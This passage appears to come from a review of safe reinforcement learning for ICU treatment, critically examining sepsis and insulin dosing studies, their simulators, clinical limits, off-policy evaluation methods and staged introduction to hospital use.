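Yan and colleagues tested the method on 18,923 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III. The simulator predicts a patient's next state by looking up similar past cases. The state has 13 variables, including oxygen saturation and urine output. It omits blood pressure and lactate, so the policy chooses vasopressor doses without using the blood pressure they are meant to raise. The reward is 1/SOFA, so it rises 36 times as much when the score falls from 2 to 1 as when it falls from 9 to 8, the change our patient needs first.

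These are the results for clinicians and four policies trained in the simulator. A policy's dose counts as agreeing with the clinician's if the two are within a set distance of each other.

| Policy | Agreement with clinicians | Estimated mortality | Average change in vasopressor dose per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | – | 6.32% | 4.34 |
| No guardian, no clinical limits | about 0% | not available | 48.1 |
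| Clinical limits only | about 0% | not available | 50.5 |
| Guardian only | 57.1% | 2.32% | 1.24 |
| Guardian and clinical limits | 54.9% | 1.38% | 4.34 |

The full method also raised the total reward by 51% over clinicians. It reduced states with low oxygen by 49.8% and states with low urine output by 19.6%, but many breaches remained. The policy with only the guardian reduced states with low urine output by 19.0%, which suggests that adding the clinical limit did little to prevent them.

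That policy imposed the guardian through a large negative reward, while the full method used a constraint. Both kept simulated patients close to the records, so a penalty can work well in practice even though it guarantees less than a constraint.

The fall in mortality from 6.32% to 1.38% is much weaker evidence, because Yan and colleagues estimated it in a nearest-neighbour simulator like the one used for training. As with MedDreamer, part of the policy's score may come from the simulator's errors. The guardian should reduce this risk, but it can't remove the simulator's errors inside the recorded region.

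### When the simulator checks the limit

Meeting clinical limits in a simulator may be little evidence that a policy is safe. Yan and colleagues report that the policy with clinical limits but no guardian reduced the number of unsafe oxygen and urine states. But its doses almost never agreed with clinicians', its fluid dose changed 76 times as much from step to step, and its simulated runs were too unstable to give a mortality estimate. It probably met the limits by taking patients into states where the simulator's predictions were wrong.

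Small simulator errors can add up and undermine a limit on future states. If the simulator misplaces at most 0.01 of the probability at each step, the errors can total 24 × 0.01 = 0.24 over 24 steps, or four days of four-hour decisions. When the simulator predicts a 2% chance of breaching the limit, the true chance could then be as high as 26%. The overlap calculation used earlier for simulated survival lowers this worst case only slightly, to about 23%.

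A single type of event missing from the simulator can produce an error of this size. If our patient has a 1% chance at each step of a sudden fall in pressure, and the simulator leaves such falls out, about 21% of patients like her will have one within 24 steps while the simulator predicts none. In other cases the simulator's errors may cancel, and the true figure may be close to 2%. The team can't tell from the simulated breach rate which case it is in.

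The team can allow for simulator error by requiring a lower breach rate in the simulator than on the ward. However, a predicted rate of 2% guarantees a true rate below 5% only if the errors over 24 steps add up to less than 0.03, an average of 0.00125 per step. As with the safe horizon, the team cannot confirm that the error is that small.

Limits on the dose avoid this problem. The program can check a dose before the patient gets it, so it can enforce a cap, a maximum change between doses, a daily total or a ban on combining two drugs without predicting anything. A rule such as "no extra fluid while oxygen saturation is below 92%" needs an accurate current reading, but no prediction. But dose limits protect against less, since no cap on vasopressors can ensure that our patient's pressure stays above 65.

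### Breaches between decisions

A policy that checks its limits every four hours can miss a breach that starts and ends between checks. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that chooses both the treatment and the time of the next check. The method allows at most a fixed number of checks, K, and requires the patient to stay within the limit at every moment of the course with probability at least 1 − α.

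The method turns this into a stricter limit at each check. Suppose lactate must stay below 8.5 mmol/L, and could rise by at most 1.5 before the next check. The policy then has to keep it at or below 7 now. In general, the condition is

g(x) + L · h(x, Δt) ≤ 0,

where x is the patient's state and g(x) ≤ 0 means that she is within the limit. The margin h bounds how far her state could move during the wait Δt, and L converts that movement into the largest possible change in g. The margin grows with the waiting time, so a patient near the limit needs an earlier check. To keep the overall risk below α, the method allows a risk of α/(2K) at each check for an unusually large disturbance, and the same again for failing the stricter limit. With α = 5% and eight checks, each of these is about 0.3%.

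Nobody knows how fast a real patient's state could change, so Wang and colleagues propose estimating the margin from recorded changes between measurements. They acknowledge that this uses only the values at the start and end of each interval. If lactate rises from 6 to 10 and returns to 6 before the next blood test, the recorded change is zero.

In the experiments, they replaced even this margin with a constant because the adaptive one made training unstable. A large enough constant would still be safe, but it doesn't grow with the waiting time, so it doesn't push the policy to check sooner when a patient is unstable. The experiments therefore don't test the adaptive margin, the part of the method that links safety to the timing of checks.

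The main simulator is a neural network with added random variation, fitted to one patient from MIMIC-III. Wang and colleagues trained policies in it with four algorithms, two of which enforce the lactate limit. Each algorithm either chose when to make its eight checks or spaced them equally. The table gives the share of 500 simulated runs that stayed within the limit from hour 20 onwards, and the mean lactate in mmol/L.

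| Algorithm | Chosen times: within limit | Chosen times: lactate | Equal intervals: within limit | Equal intervals: lactate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO, enforces the limit | 100.0% | 6.23 | 0.6% | 8.53 |
| PCPO, enforces the limit | 99.6% | 5.83 | 4.6% | 7.85 |
| SAC, no limit | 25.8% | 6.60 | 0.0% | 8.24 |
| TRPO, no limit | 3.2% | 9.75 | 0.2% | 8.54 |

In this simulator, only the combination of a limit and flexible timing worked. But a score of 100% means only that lactate stayed below 8.5 after hour 20. Wang and colleagues question this threshold, noting that doctors consider lactate above 2 abnormal and that values above 4 are associated with significantly higher mortality. The policy that scored 100% still had a mean lactate of 6.23.

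Meeting the limit also didn't guarantee good care by the study's own measures. PCPO with chosen times stayed within the limit in 99.6% of runs, but its rate of appropriate intensification was only 16%, compared with 88% for CPO. This rate is meant to show whether a policy steps up treatment when a patient deteriorates.

Wang and colleagues trained and tested the policies in the same simulator, so these results can't show what would happen if its predictions were wrong. They say they were testing the control method, not tackling the harder problem of learning from incomplete records. They ran supplementary tests in simulators fitted to groups of patients.

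### Exact answers about a finished policy

Running a policy many times in a simulator estimates how often it breaks a limit. *Probabilistic model checking* instead calculates the exact probability from the transition table. Gross applied the tool COOL-MC to ICU-Sepsis, a public simulator with 716 patient states and 25 dose pairs, built from the records of about 17,000 MIMIC-III patients.

A fixed policy selects only one treatment in each state, so the tool needs to follow only the transitions that can occur under that policy. For the policy Gross trained, this cut the number of transitions from 112,821 to 35,045. The tool also labels states by their clinical measurements, so a user can ask, for example, how likely a patient is to survive without ever having a high SOFA score.

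Gross first calculated what any policy could achieve in this simulator. "Low" pressure here means the lowest quarter of values, and "high" SOFA or lactate means the highest quarter.

| Event | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | 63.3% | 87.5% |
| Survival without ever having high SOFA | 29.9% | 46.7% |
| High SOFA and high lactate together | 20.5% | 41.5% |
| Low blood pressure at some point | 52.7% | – |
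| High SOFA at some point | 44.3% | – |
| High SOFA and low pressure together | 18.7% | – |

The lower bounds help identify limits that no policy could meet. For example, if a hospital required that no more than 10% of patients ever have low pressure, every policy would fail, partly because some patients already have low pressure when they arrive.

Gross then trained a neural network to copy the best policy, and continued its training with a filter that replaced any dose that wasn't optimal for survival in the simulator with one that was. The filter didn't enforce clinical limits, so the experiment doesn't test whether a filter can enforce doctors' rules. The finished policy reached 87.5% survival, the highest possible. At some point, it gave 54% of patients the maximum fluid dose without a vasopressor, and 10% the maximum dose of both.

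The policy had a perfect survival score, but it relied most on one input, the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours. When Gross removed inputs one at a time, survival fell most without this one. A second test, which shuffled each input's values, ranked it as the most important in 93.4% of states. Gross suggests that the policy may have learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient. Alternatively, the network may use the fluid value to identify states, since each of the 716 states has its own fixed set of measurements. Either approach could fail on a ward, where patients can be in very different conditions after receiving the same amount of fluid.

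The probabilities are exact for the simulator, but many of the simulator's transitions are themselves estimated from few patients, and its records date from 2001 to 2012. Gross notes that ICU-Sepsis is a benchmark and should not guide medical practice. The best policy in ICU-Sepsis has a mortality of 12.5%, compared with 1.38% for the policy of Yan and colleagues. The figures aren't directly comparable, because ICU-Sepsis counts deaths within 90 days, while Yan and colleagues count deaths during the simulated course. But a gap this wide between simulators built from the same database is a reason to distrust either figure as a forecast.

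### A safety rate of 99.9%

Qin and colleagues built a decision-support system around a learned simulator, which they call a digital twin. Before the system applies a treatment, a rule-based gate checks vital signs and contraindications. Their *safety rate* is the share of steps on which the recommended treatment passes this gate without a fallback or an expert's override.

The tests used artificial patients. In the first experiment, all five methods had a safety rate of 0.999, although one earned less than half the reward of the best and was far more erratic. In the second, in which the methods kept learning from a stream of patients, all five had a safety rate of 1.0. Because the rates were identical within each experiment, they can't show that one method is safer than another.

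The 99.9% safety rate also doesn't show that the patients were within safe limits. The gate's range for glucose is 0.3 to 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. The artificial patients start with glucose values drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.2, so about 32% of them start outside the range. An episode lasts at most 50 steps, so the first steps of these patients alone would make up at least 0.6% of all steps. If the gate failed every step with glucose out of range, the safety rate would be at most about 99.4%. The gate must therefore pass many treatments for patients whose glucose is already outside its range.

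The safety rate can show that the methods seldom recommended something the gate would block. This is useful because frequent blocking would suggest that a policy relies on forbidden treatments. But the same rules restrict the treatments and define success, so a harm that the rules omit can't lower the rate. The rate also counts steps instead of patients. If 0.1% of steps fail and each patient's treatment lasts 50 steps, as many as 5% of patients could have a failure.

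A more informative report would give the share of patients for whom each clinical limit was broken, how long each breach lasted, and how often the gate intervened. It should also include harms that the gate doesn't check for.

### Who sets the limits

In all four studies, the researchers set the limits themselves. Yan and colleagues took theirs from published guidelines on sepsis and kidney injury. Wang and colleagues chose 8.5 mmol/L to allow for the complexity of sepsis, and recommend consulting intensive-care specialists about a better value. Gross based the limits on quarters of the data, says medical interpretation is outside his expertise, and wants clinicians to help define the safety requirements. Qin and colleagues list their fixed thresholds as a limitation.

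For each limit, doctors need to decide the threshold, how long a breach must last before it matters, and which patients need a different limit. For some people with severe chronic lung disease, doctors aim for an oxygen saturation of 88% to 92%, so a floor of 92% would count successful treatment as a breach. Doctors should also say whether each limit is a prohibition or a target. A maximum dose can be a prohibition because the program controls the dose, but a minimum blood pressure can only be a target because no policy can guarantee it.

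### When no permitted treatment is good

Our patient arrives with a pressure of 58, below the 65 limit before the policy makes its first decision. If the team counts this as a breach, a constrained objective may have no solution. The algorithm then keeps raising λ because expected harm never falls to d. Survival carries less and less weight, until training only minimises breaches.

Before training, the team can find the lowest achievable breach rate by optimising for that alone, as Gross did for low pressure. If that rate is above d, the limit can't be met and needs rewriting. For example, the team could allow six hours for treatment to work and count only patients whose pressure is still below 65 after that.

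Limits can also conflict. Suppose our patient is already on the maximum vasopressor dose, her lungs are too full for more fluid, and her blood pressure is still 58. A filter can block both a higher dose and more fluid, but it can't supply a better treatment. When oxygen is critically low, the system of Qin and colleagues switches to a conservative treatment and asks an expert. Wang and colleagues say that a backup controller should take over when a patient leaves the range of states the policy was designed for.

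Conservative treatment can be unsafe. Giving our patient less vasopressor, for example, would lower her blood pressure further. The hospital should therefore decide in advance which limits take priority and who takes over when they conflict. In this case the system should withhold its recommendation and alert the doctor that the dose cap, the fluid limit and the pressure target can't all be met. The doctor might then exceed the cap for an hour while the team looks for a source of infection to drain.

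## Testing the policy before and during use on patients

A dose cap can stop a policy from giving our patient too much vasopressor, but it can't show whether she would do better than under usual care. A team can estimate this without treating anyone, either by looking at the outcomes of recorded patients whom clinicians happened to treat as the policy would have, or by running the policy in a simulator and counting the survivors. Both methods depend on patient records, and some flaws in the records bias both estimates in the same way.

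### Reweighting recorded patients

*Importance sampling* gives a recorded patient more weight if the new policy would have been likely to choose the treatments she got. Her weight is

ρ = Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / b(aₜ | sₜ),

the product over all her decisions of the new policy's probability for her treatment, divided by the clinicians' probability. *Weighted importance sampling* then estimates the policy's value as

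Σᵢ ρᵢ Gᵢ / Σᵢ ρᵢ,

where Gᵢ is the total reward of patient i. The unweighted version divides by the number of patients instead. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, explain that the weighted version accepts some bias in exchange for an estimate that varies less.

Suppose 100 similar patients each needed two dosing decisions. Clinicians chose the high dose 20% of the time, and the new policy would choose it 80% of the time. Each high dose multiplies a patient's importance weight by 4, and each low dose divides it by 4.

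| Doses received | Patients | Survivors | Weight of each patient | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, high | 4 | 4 | 16 | 64% |
| One of each | 32 | 24 | 1 | 32% |
| Low, low | 64 | 48 | 0.0625 | 4% |

Of the 100 patients, 76 survived under the clinicians, and estimated survival under the new policy is 91%. But if one of the four patients in the top row had died, the estimate would fall to 75%.

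The *effective sample size* measures how many patients the estimate really depends on. It equals (Σρ)² / Σρ², which here is 9.5 patients instead of 100. It shrinks quickly as decisions accumulate. With the same probabilities at each of our patient's eighteen decisions, a hospital would need about 16 billion patients for an effective sample size of ten. Policies closer to the clinicians' choices give a larger effective sample size, but it is still too small. If a policy with one fixed choice per state agreed with clinicians 70% of the time, only about 35 of the 21,233 sepsis patients in MedDreamer's data would have received the treatments it chose at all eighteen decisions.

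Reweighting also shares the weaknesses of a simulator that counts outcomes. In the dose example, a policy that always gives the rare dose matches only the four patients who got it, all of whom survived. Its estimated survival is therefore 100%, the same as the simulator's prediction. The weights also correct only for differences between patients that the chart records. If doctors gave the rare dose to 40 patients who were already recovering, and the chart didn't show this, the estimate would again be 100%.

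*Doubly robust* estimation combines the two approaches by correcting a model's prediction with the weighted difference between actual and predicted outcomes. If the model predicts 50% survival on the rare dose, the four survivors raise the estimate by 50 points, back to 100%. The correction helps when the model is wrong and many patients in the data received the new treatment, but here it depends on the same four patients.

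### Five estimators and a known answer

Nobody knows the true value of a new policy for real patients, so researchers test off-policy estimators on simulated patients. In *EpiCare*, a benchmark presented at NeurIPS in 2024, Hargrave, Spaeth and Grosenick generated eight fictitious diseases with hidden states, overlapping symptoms and 16 treatments. For each disease, they simulated a trial with 131,072 patients, trained policies on the results, and ran each policy on new simulated patients to find its true return. They compared these true returns with estimates from five common off-policy methods.

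The table shows the typical error of weighted importance sampling and of a regression model that predicts returns directly. For scale, the best policy for one of the diseases had a true return of about 79.

| Learning method | Error, weighted importance sampling | Error, regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning, which copies recorded treatments | 2.3 | 12.3 |
| AWAC | 4.3 | 11.8 |
| CQL | 10.7 | 106.4 |
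| DQN | 10.9 | 93.5 |
| IQL | 35.0 | 46.9 |
| TD3+BC | 36.2 | 50.6 |
| EDAC | 61.4 | 23.0 |

The estimates were reasonable only for behaviour cloning and AWAC, which chose the recorded treatment most often but were not among the best performers. CQL performed best overall, but an error of 10.7 is several times the gap between CQL and the next two methods on the disease above, so the estimates couldn't have ranked the three reliably.

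Hargrave and colleagues consider this an optimistic test, and in one important respect it is, because their simulated trial assigned treatments at random, with probabilities that didn't depend on a doctor's private impression of the patient. In hospital records, treatment may depend on such impressions, and the team also has to estimate the clinicians' probabilities. However, the benchmark's direct method is a simple regression, so we can't infer from its large errors how well a good simulator would have done.

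### Choosing among 500 policies

The AI Clinician was the best-known policy to rely on reweighting. Riachi and colleagues describe how its developers grouped patient states in 500 ways, learned a policy for each grouping, and kept the policy whose estimated value had the highest lower confidence limit.

Using the lower limit is a sensible precaution, but with 500 policies to choose from, the best result can still be too high by chance. If all 500 were equally good and their errors independent, the highest estimate would be about three standard errors too high, so a confidence limit two standard errors below it would still exceed the true value. The real errors are correlated because every estimate used the same patients, so the bias should be smaller. A team can avoid it by evaluating the chosen policy on patients whose data were not used to choose it.

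Komorowski and colleagues tested their policy on a separate group of patients. Mortality was lowest among those whose doctors had given the doses that the policy recommended. This is encouraging, but doctors may depart from the usual doses because a patient is doing badly for reasons not recorded in the chart. Agreement with the policy could then mean that the patient was easier to treat.

Jeter and colleagues criticised the policy in 2019. *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) summarises their critique as showing that the policy depended on how the developers divided up patient states, and that its apparent advantage over clinicians came partly from the evaluation method. Another group, whose own policy is discussed below, lists further objections to the four-hour steps, the assumptions about how patients change and the difficulty of interpreting the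 policy. Komorowski and colleagues replied to some of these points.

### Running the policy in a simulator

A simulator can produce as many patients as the team wants, so its estimates hardly vary from run to run, but they can still be wrong. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, showed this with a small artificial model of sepsis that stood in for reality. They hid the patients' glucose level and diabetes status from the learning program, fitted a second simulator to the remaining data, and learned a policy from it. Evaluation in the fitted simulator overestimated how well the policy performed in the original one.

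The fitted simulator pools patients with and without diabetes, so it can overestimate a treatment's benefit when the patients who received it were already likely to do better. The optimiser tends to select treatments with overestimated benefits, and testing the resulting policy in the same simulator inflates its score through the same errors.

#### The "superhuman" policy

A fairer test uses a second simulator fitted to different patients. In *Superhuman performance on sepsis MIMIC-III data by distributional reinforcement learning*, Böck, Malle and colleagues (2022) sorted patients into 600 states, used one-hour steps, and built one simulator from 80% of the data and another from the remaining 20%, estimating the transition probabilities separately for each. They trained a policy in the first simulator, then simulated 10,000 patients in each. The table gives the percentage who recovered,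 with survival measured at 90 or 28 days.

| | Training simulator | Test simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, 90 days | 88.47 | 85.41 |
| Learned policy, 90 days | 99.80 | 88.76 |
| Clinicians, 28 days | 89.63 | 89.57 |
| Learned policy, 28 days | 99.95 | 87.08 |

Almost every patient recovered in the training simulator, a warning sign that a policy is exploiting the simulator's errors. In the test simulator, 90-day recovery fell by 11 points. This drop is a rare direct measurement of how much of a policy's success came from accidents in its training data.

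The word "superhuman" refers to the remaining lead of 3.35 points over the clinicians at 90 days. But the clinicians' result differs by 3.06 points between the two simulators, so a lead of that size could come from how the patients happened to be divided. At 28 days, the learned policy did 2.5 points worse than the clinicians. Böck and colleagues report that, across repeated random splits of the data, recovery in the test simulators fell to about the clinicians' level. Simulating 10,000 patients removes nearly all the random variation in running the policy, but adds no information about the transition probabilities.

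The policy in the table also differs slightly from the optimal one. When the researchers used the best treatment in every state, some simulated patients cycled between the same states and never left the hospital, so they tested a version that picks the best treatment half the time, the second-best a quarter of the time, and so on. A doctor following the program would presumably want to know which version was scored.

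### EHR-MPC, a planner for eight hospitals

Most of the policies above use data from MIMIC or from artificial patients. *EHR-MPC* (Pickard, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses much newer records, from 36,930 intensive-care patients at eight hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system between 2022 and 2026. The researchers trained the simulator on the whole group and evaluated treatment on the patients with a recorded diagnosis of sepsis, about 11% of the total.

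The simulator works like a language model. The researchers converted each record into a sequence of tokens, such as "lactate in this range", "hydrocortisone given" or "four hours have passed", and trained a network with 75 million parameters to predict the next token. The median record has about 20,000 tokens, but the network can process only 512 at a time.

EHR-MPC has no fixed policy. It plans as follows each time a treatment is due.

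1. Take the patient's record up to now and add a token for a candidate treatment. The options are a vasopressor, an antibiotic, a steroid or none of these.
2. Let the simulator continue the record until it has produced six four-hour tokens, or about a day.
3. Pass the network's final internal state to a smaller network that predicts the risk of death or the change in SOFA.
4. Choose the option with the best prediction, give the first treatment, and plan again when new measurements arrive.

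A doctor can change the goal without retraining the simulator, and Pickard and colleagues suggest that doctors could also inspect the predicted course behind each recommendation. However, the implementation always picks the most likely next token instead of drawing one at random. If a treatment had a 70% chance of helping our patient and a 30% chance of causing a collapse, the simulated day might well show only the recovery.

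#### Twenty steroid tokens

Corticosteroids are a good test case because doctors have argued for decades about who should get them in sepsis. Pickard and colleagues tested how the simulator responds to drugs by inserting 1 to 20 copies of a drug token for patients with a SOFA score of at least 6, using more copies to represent a higher dose. They then simulated 24 hours and predicted the risk of death.

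| Tokens inserted | Steroid | Vasopressor | Antibiotic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| 6 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| 8 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| 12 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 15 | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| 18 | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The risk rises from 0.33 to 0.41 between two and four steroid tokens and shows hardly any trend up to ten tokens, so the steroid response is not the consistent, monotonic decrease that Pickard and colleagues describe. Nearly all of the decrease comes from the longest runs of steroid tokens.

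A fall from 38% to 12% is also much too large to take at face value. In two large septic shock trials published in 2018, hydrocortisone with fludrocortisone reduced 90-day mortality by about six percentage points, and hydrocortisone alone made no significant difference. The predicted fall may be so large because patients have to stay alive to receive repeated doses, so long runs of steroid tokens in the records come disproportionately from survivors. Alternatively, twenty copies in a row may be so unlike any real record that the network's output means little.

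The vasopressor results suggest both kinds of problem. Predicted risk rises to 0.73 at ten tokens, as it would if doctors gave the most vasopressor to the sickest patients. It then falls to 0.52 at twenty, though there is no obvious clinical reason for the higher dose to be safer. The antibiotic figures vary by up to 13 points without a pattern. A planner that picks the lowest of several such predictions will often make its choice because of noise.

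Pickard and colleagues conclude that the simulator's accuracy and its sensitivity to drugs support using it for planning. Sensitivity is necessary, because a planner can't choose between drugs that make no difference to the prediction. But it shows only that a drug token can change the simulator's predictions, not that the drug would change a patient's condition in the same direction.

#### Both retrospective tests

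Pickard and colleagues compared EHR-MPC with clinicians and with a Q-network, which learns the value of each treatment directly from the records. With weighted importance sampling, EHR-MPC and the Q-network both scored higher than clinicians, and their confidence intervals overlapped.

Yet when the goal is to reduce mortality, EHR-MPC gives steroids more often than clinicians do, and the Q-network gives them less often. The reweighting test therefore favours both changes over usual care and can't show which is right. Pickard and colleagues prefer EHR-MPC's policy because it fits a review of trials that found steroids probably reduce deaths. The review gives it some support, but a simulator that wrongly attributed survival to steroids would lead to the same policy, and the trials don't show that EHR-MPC gives steroids to the right patients.

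The researchers capped each decision's importance-sampling weight at 10 to keep the estimate stable, but this introduces bias. They also scored a softened version of the policy that gives every option some probability, whereas the planner always takes the option with the best prediction. EHR-MPC's choices differed from the clinicians' more than the Q-network's did, and importance sampling is least reliable when such differences are large.

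In the second test, the researchers started each patient from the first day in intensive care and let each policy choose a treatment every day inside the simulator. EHR-MPC consistently beat the Q-network. But unlike the Q-network, EHR-MPC chooses treatments by using the simulator to predict which will score best, and the researchers used the same simulator to score both policies.

#### Planning with an earlier checkpoint

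Pickard and colleagues recognised this problem and tried to separate the model used for planning from the one used for scoring. They planned with a checkpoint (a copy of the network saved during training) from 40% of the way through training and scored the results with a later one. EHR-MPC still beat the clinicians, with only a modest drop in performance that was larger for mortality than for SOFA. They say this rules out the concern that EHR-MPC is merely exploiting a shared model.

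The test rules out the possibility that the planner depended on quirks found only in the earlier checkpoint, because its advantage would then have vanished under the later one. But both checkpoints come from the same network, trained on the same patients, with their records encoded in the same tokens. Both can therefore contain any error that comes from the records, such as confounding by indication. The later checkpoint fits the records more closely, so it may even reproduce a false association more strongly.

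Suppose a drug has no effect, but doctors gave it mostly to robust patients, so both checkpoints predict that it raises survival by 10 points. The earlier checkpoint adds another 4 points by mistake because its training is unfinished. The planner therefore chooses the drug based on a predicted gain of 14 points, while the later checkpoint predicts a gain of 10. The policy appears to perform modestly worse than expected but still clearly better than clinicians, even though the drug does not help real patients.

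A more demanding test would fit the judge to different patients, as Böck and colleagues did. With eight hospitals, the team could train the planner's simulator on some and the judge on the others, ideally using a different kind of model for the judge. This would expose errors due to small samples or one hospital's practices. But if doctors at all eight hospitals give steroids to the same kinds of patients for the same unrecorded reasons, both models would still have the same error.

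Pickard and colleagues are more cautious in their list of limits, where they say that training doesn't guarantee a correct model of how patients respond, that the records are confounded by treatment indication, and that the simulator may generate unreliable patient trajectories for treatments with little data. They consider neither retrospective test sufficient alone, but treat agreement between the two as stronger evidence. How much stronger depends on whether the same problem could affect both tests. A few heavily weighted patients can distort one test without affecting the other, but an unrecorded reason for treatment could easily bias both. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, advises using agreement between estimators as a diagnostic while taking their shared assumptions into account.

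### Language models with access to a simulator

General-purpose language models know a good deal of medicine, which might help them catch a simulator's stranger predictions. Wu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* before building their own system, SepsisAgent. They fitted a simulator to sepsis patients from MIMIC-IV and let three language models use it to compare fluid and vasopressor doses on 725 recorded stays. In another condition, they added short clinical advice from sepsis guidelines.

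| | Doubly robust value | Weighted importance sampling | Guideline adherence | Overdosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 5.06 | 5.27 | 94.8% | 0.19% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6.13 | 6.59 | 80.6% | 2.18% |
| with simulator | 7.61 | 6.69 | 84.1% | 2.87% |
| with simulator and advice | 7.31 | 5.21 | 94.0% | 1.60% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 8.17 | 9.09 | 96.4% | 2.58% |
| with simulator | 4.05 | 10.01 | 93.6% | 2.60% |
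| with simulator and advice | 4.49 | 7.78 | 95.2% | 1.16% |
| o3 | 8.32 | 9.17 | 90.6% | 1.57% |
| with simulator | 8.78 | 9.98 | 92.1% | 1.72% |
| with simulator and advice | 9.46 | 10.27 | 96.9% | 0.24% |

Access to the simulator had mixed effects. For Gemini-3-Flash, one estimate of policy value halved and the other rose. All three models overdosed slightly more often. Wu and colleagues explain that a model may misread the simulated response and choose a dose that helps over the next few hours but worsens the longer-term outcome. Adding guideline advice brought overdosing below its original level in all three models, although Gemini-3-Flash's estimated value remained lower than it was originally. Newer language models may use a simulator better.

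The table also gives a reason to doubt the value estimates. GPT-4.1-mini, with no simulator and no special training, scored higher than the intensive-care clinicians on both estimates, yet it followed the guidelines less often and overdosed more than ten times as often. Its high scores may be due more to how the estimators work than to the quality of its treatment.

Wu and colleagues responded by training a language model for the task. They first trained it to predict patients' outcomes and recommend single treatments, then to imitate worked examples of proposing a dose, simulating it and revising it. Finally, they trained it by reinforcement learning inside the simulator. They report that the model, SepsisAgent, had the highest off-policy value and the best safety profile of the methods they tested, and that it predicted deaths and vasopressor needs better even without the simulator. Like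 any other policy trained in a simulator, SepsisAgent could learn to exploit the simulator's errors during the final stage.

Another approach is to make the policy easier to evaluate. Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, trained a language model to imitate clinicians, sampled several doses from it, and used a separate network to choose among them by estimated long-term value. The method uses no simulator. The researchers can calculate the new policy's exact probability of choosing each of the 25 dose pairs, and therefore its exact contribution to each importance weight.

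On held-out MIMIC-III patients, the doubly robust estimate for the policy was 0.214 higher than for clinicians (95% confidence interval 0.091 to 0.300). Drawing only N candidates also limits how much the policy can differ from the imitation model, since no dose can become more than N times as likely as it was under that model. But this limit applies to each decision separately, so even with two candidates, eighteen decisions could multiply a patient's importance weight by up to 2¹⁸, or about 262,000.

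### Sixteen patients with diabetes

None of the sepsis studies above reports treating a patient on a policy's advice, but an insulin policy called RL-DITR has been used to advise on patients' treatment. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) built it in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*. It learned insulin doses by interacting with a patient model trained on hospital records.

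The researchers worked in simulation before testing the system on the ward. In a blinded review, the system's doses compared well with those of junior and intermediate-level doctors. The researchers then ran a feasibility trial in 16 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Average daily blood glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, which met the trial's target, and no patient had severe hypoglycaemia or high glucose with ketosis.

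The trial had no control group, so it can't show that RL-DITR caused the improvement or did better than a doctor would have. Patients with high glucose usually improve once hospital staff start adjusting their insulin. The safety result is reassuring but weak, because no severe events in 16 patients is compatible with a true rate as high as 17%. Wang, Liu and colleagues call the results preliminary and ask for larger and more varied studies.

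Insulin dosing is also easier to start with than sepsis treatment. Staff measure glucose several times a day, a dose takes effect within hours, and staff can treat low glucose quickly if they catch it. With fluids and vasopressors, harm may not be apparent for days, and nobody can be sure which dose caused it.

### Introducing a policy in stages

Zhao's evidence ladder has six rungs: stating the problem, checking what the records can reveal, estimating the policy's value, stress testing, prospective evaluation, and monitoring after launch. A high score on one rung can't make up for a gap lower down. The ladder is one author's proposal, based on a narrative review, and nobody has shown that following it prevents harm. But its order is sensible, because patients are exposed to the policy only after easier tests could have ruled it out.

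For our patient's hospital, the later rungs might look like this.

1. *Replay on old cases.* The team runs the policy on records from other hospitals and later years, reports at least two kinds of estimate with their effective sample sizes, and includes simple protocols in the comparison. Doctors read the cases where the policy differs most from what happened.
2. *Silent running.* The policy receives live data and records its recommendations, but no one treating the patient sees them.
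3. *Limited decision support.* A few trained doctors see the recommendations and decide whether to follow them.
4. *A controlled trial.* The hospital assigns patients, wards or periods at random to care with or without the policy.
5. *Monitored use.* The team keeps tracking doses, outcomes and overrides, with a plan for switching the policy off.

Reading old cases can reveal faults that a value estimate misses. Riachi and colleagues report that the sepsis policy of Raghu and colleagues recommended less aggressive treatment for the sickest patients. An intensive-care doctor could have spotted this fault at once. Almost all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment, so the program had almost no examples of what happens without it.

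Silent running tests whether the policy works with live data. Pickard and colleagues note that laboratory results and diagnoses can have delayed or uncertain timestamps. A lactate result marked "noon" in the archive may not reach a live system until one o'clock, so a policy that looked good on old records may have relied on information it won't have in time. The team can also check how often the policy's recommendations would breach clinical limits, rather than how often they satisfy its own gate. Silent running can't show whether the recommended doses help, because patients still get the doctors' treatment.

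#### Abstaining

Zhao argues that uncertainty should change what a system does. Depending on the source of the uncertainty, the system might withhold a recommendation, request another test, offer fewer options or call a doctor. For our patient, it might withhold a recommendation if fewer than a set number of similar patients had received the proposed dose, or if plausible simulators gave conflicting predictions of whether the dose would help.

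Abstention can make a policy look better than it is. If the system declines to advise on the sickest fifth of patients, mortality among the rest can be low even if its recommendations are poor. The team should report results for all eligible patients, and how often and for whom the system abstained.

#### Overriding

If doctors can accept, change or ignore a recommendation, the hospital is testing a joint policy of doctor and program. Zhao recommends deciding in advance who can override the system and how the team will analyse overrides, and recording how long doctors take to respond. Doctors may follow a bad recommendation because they are busy or trust the program too much, so the right to override recommendations is a limited safeguard.

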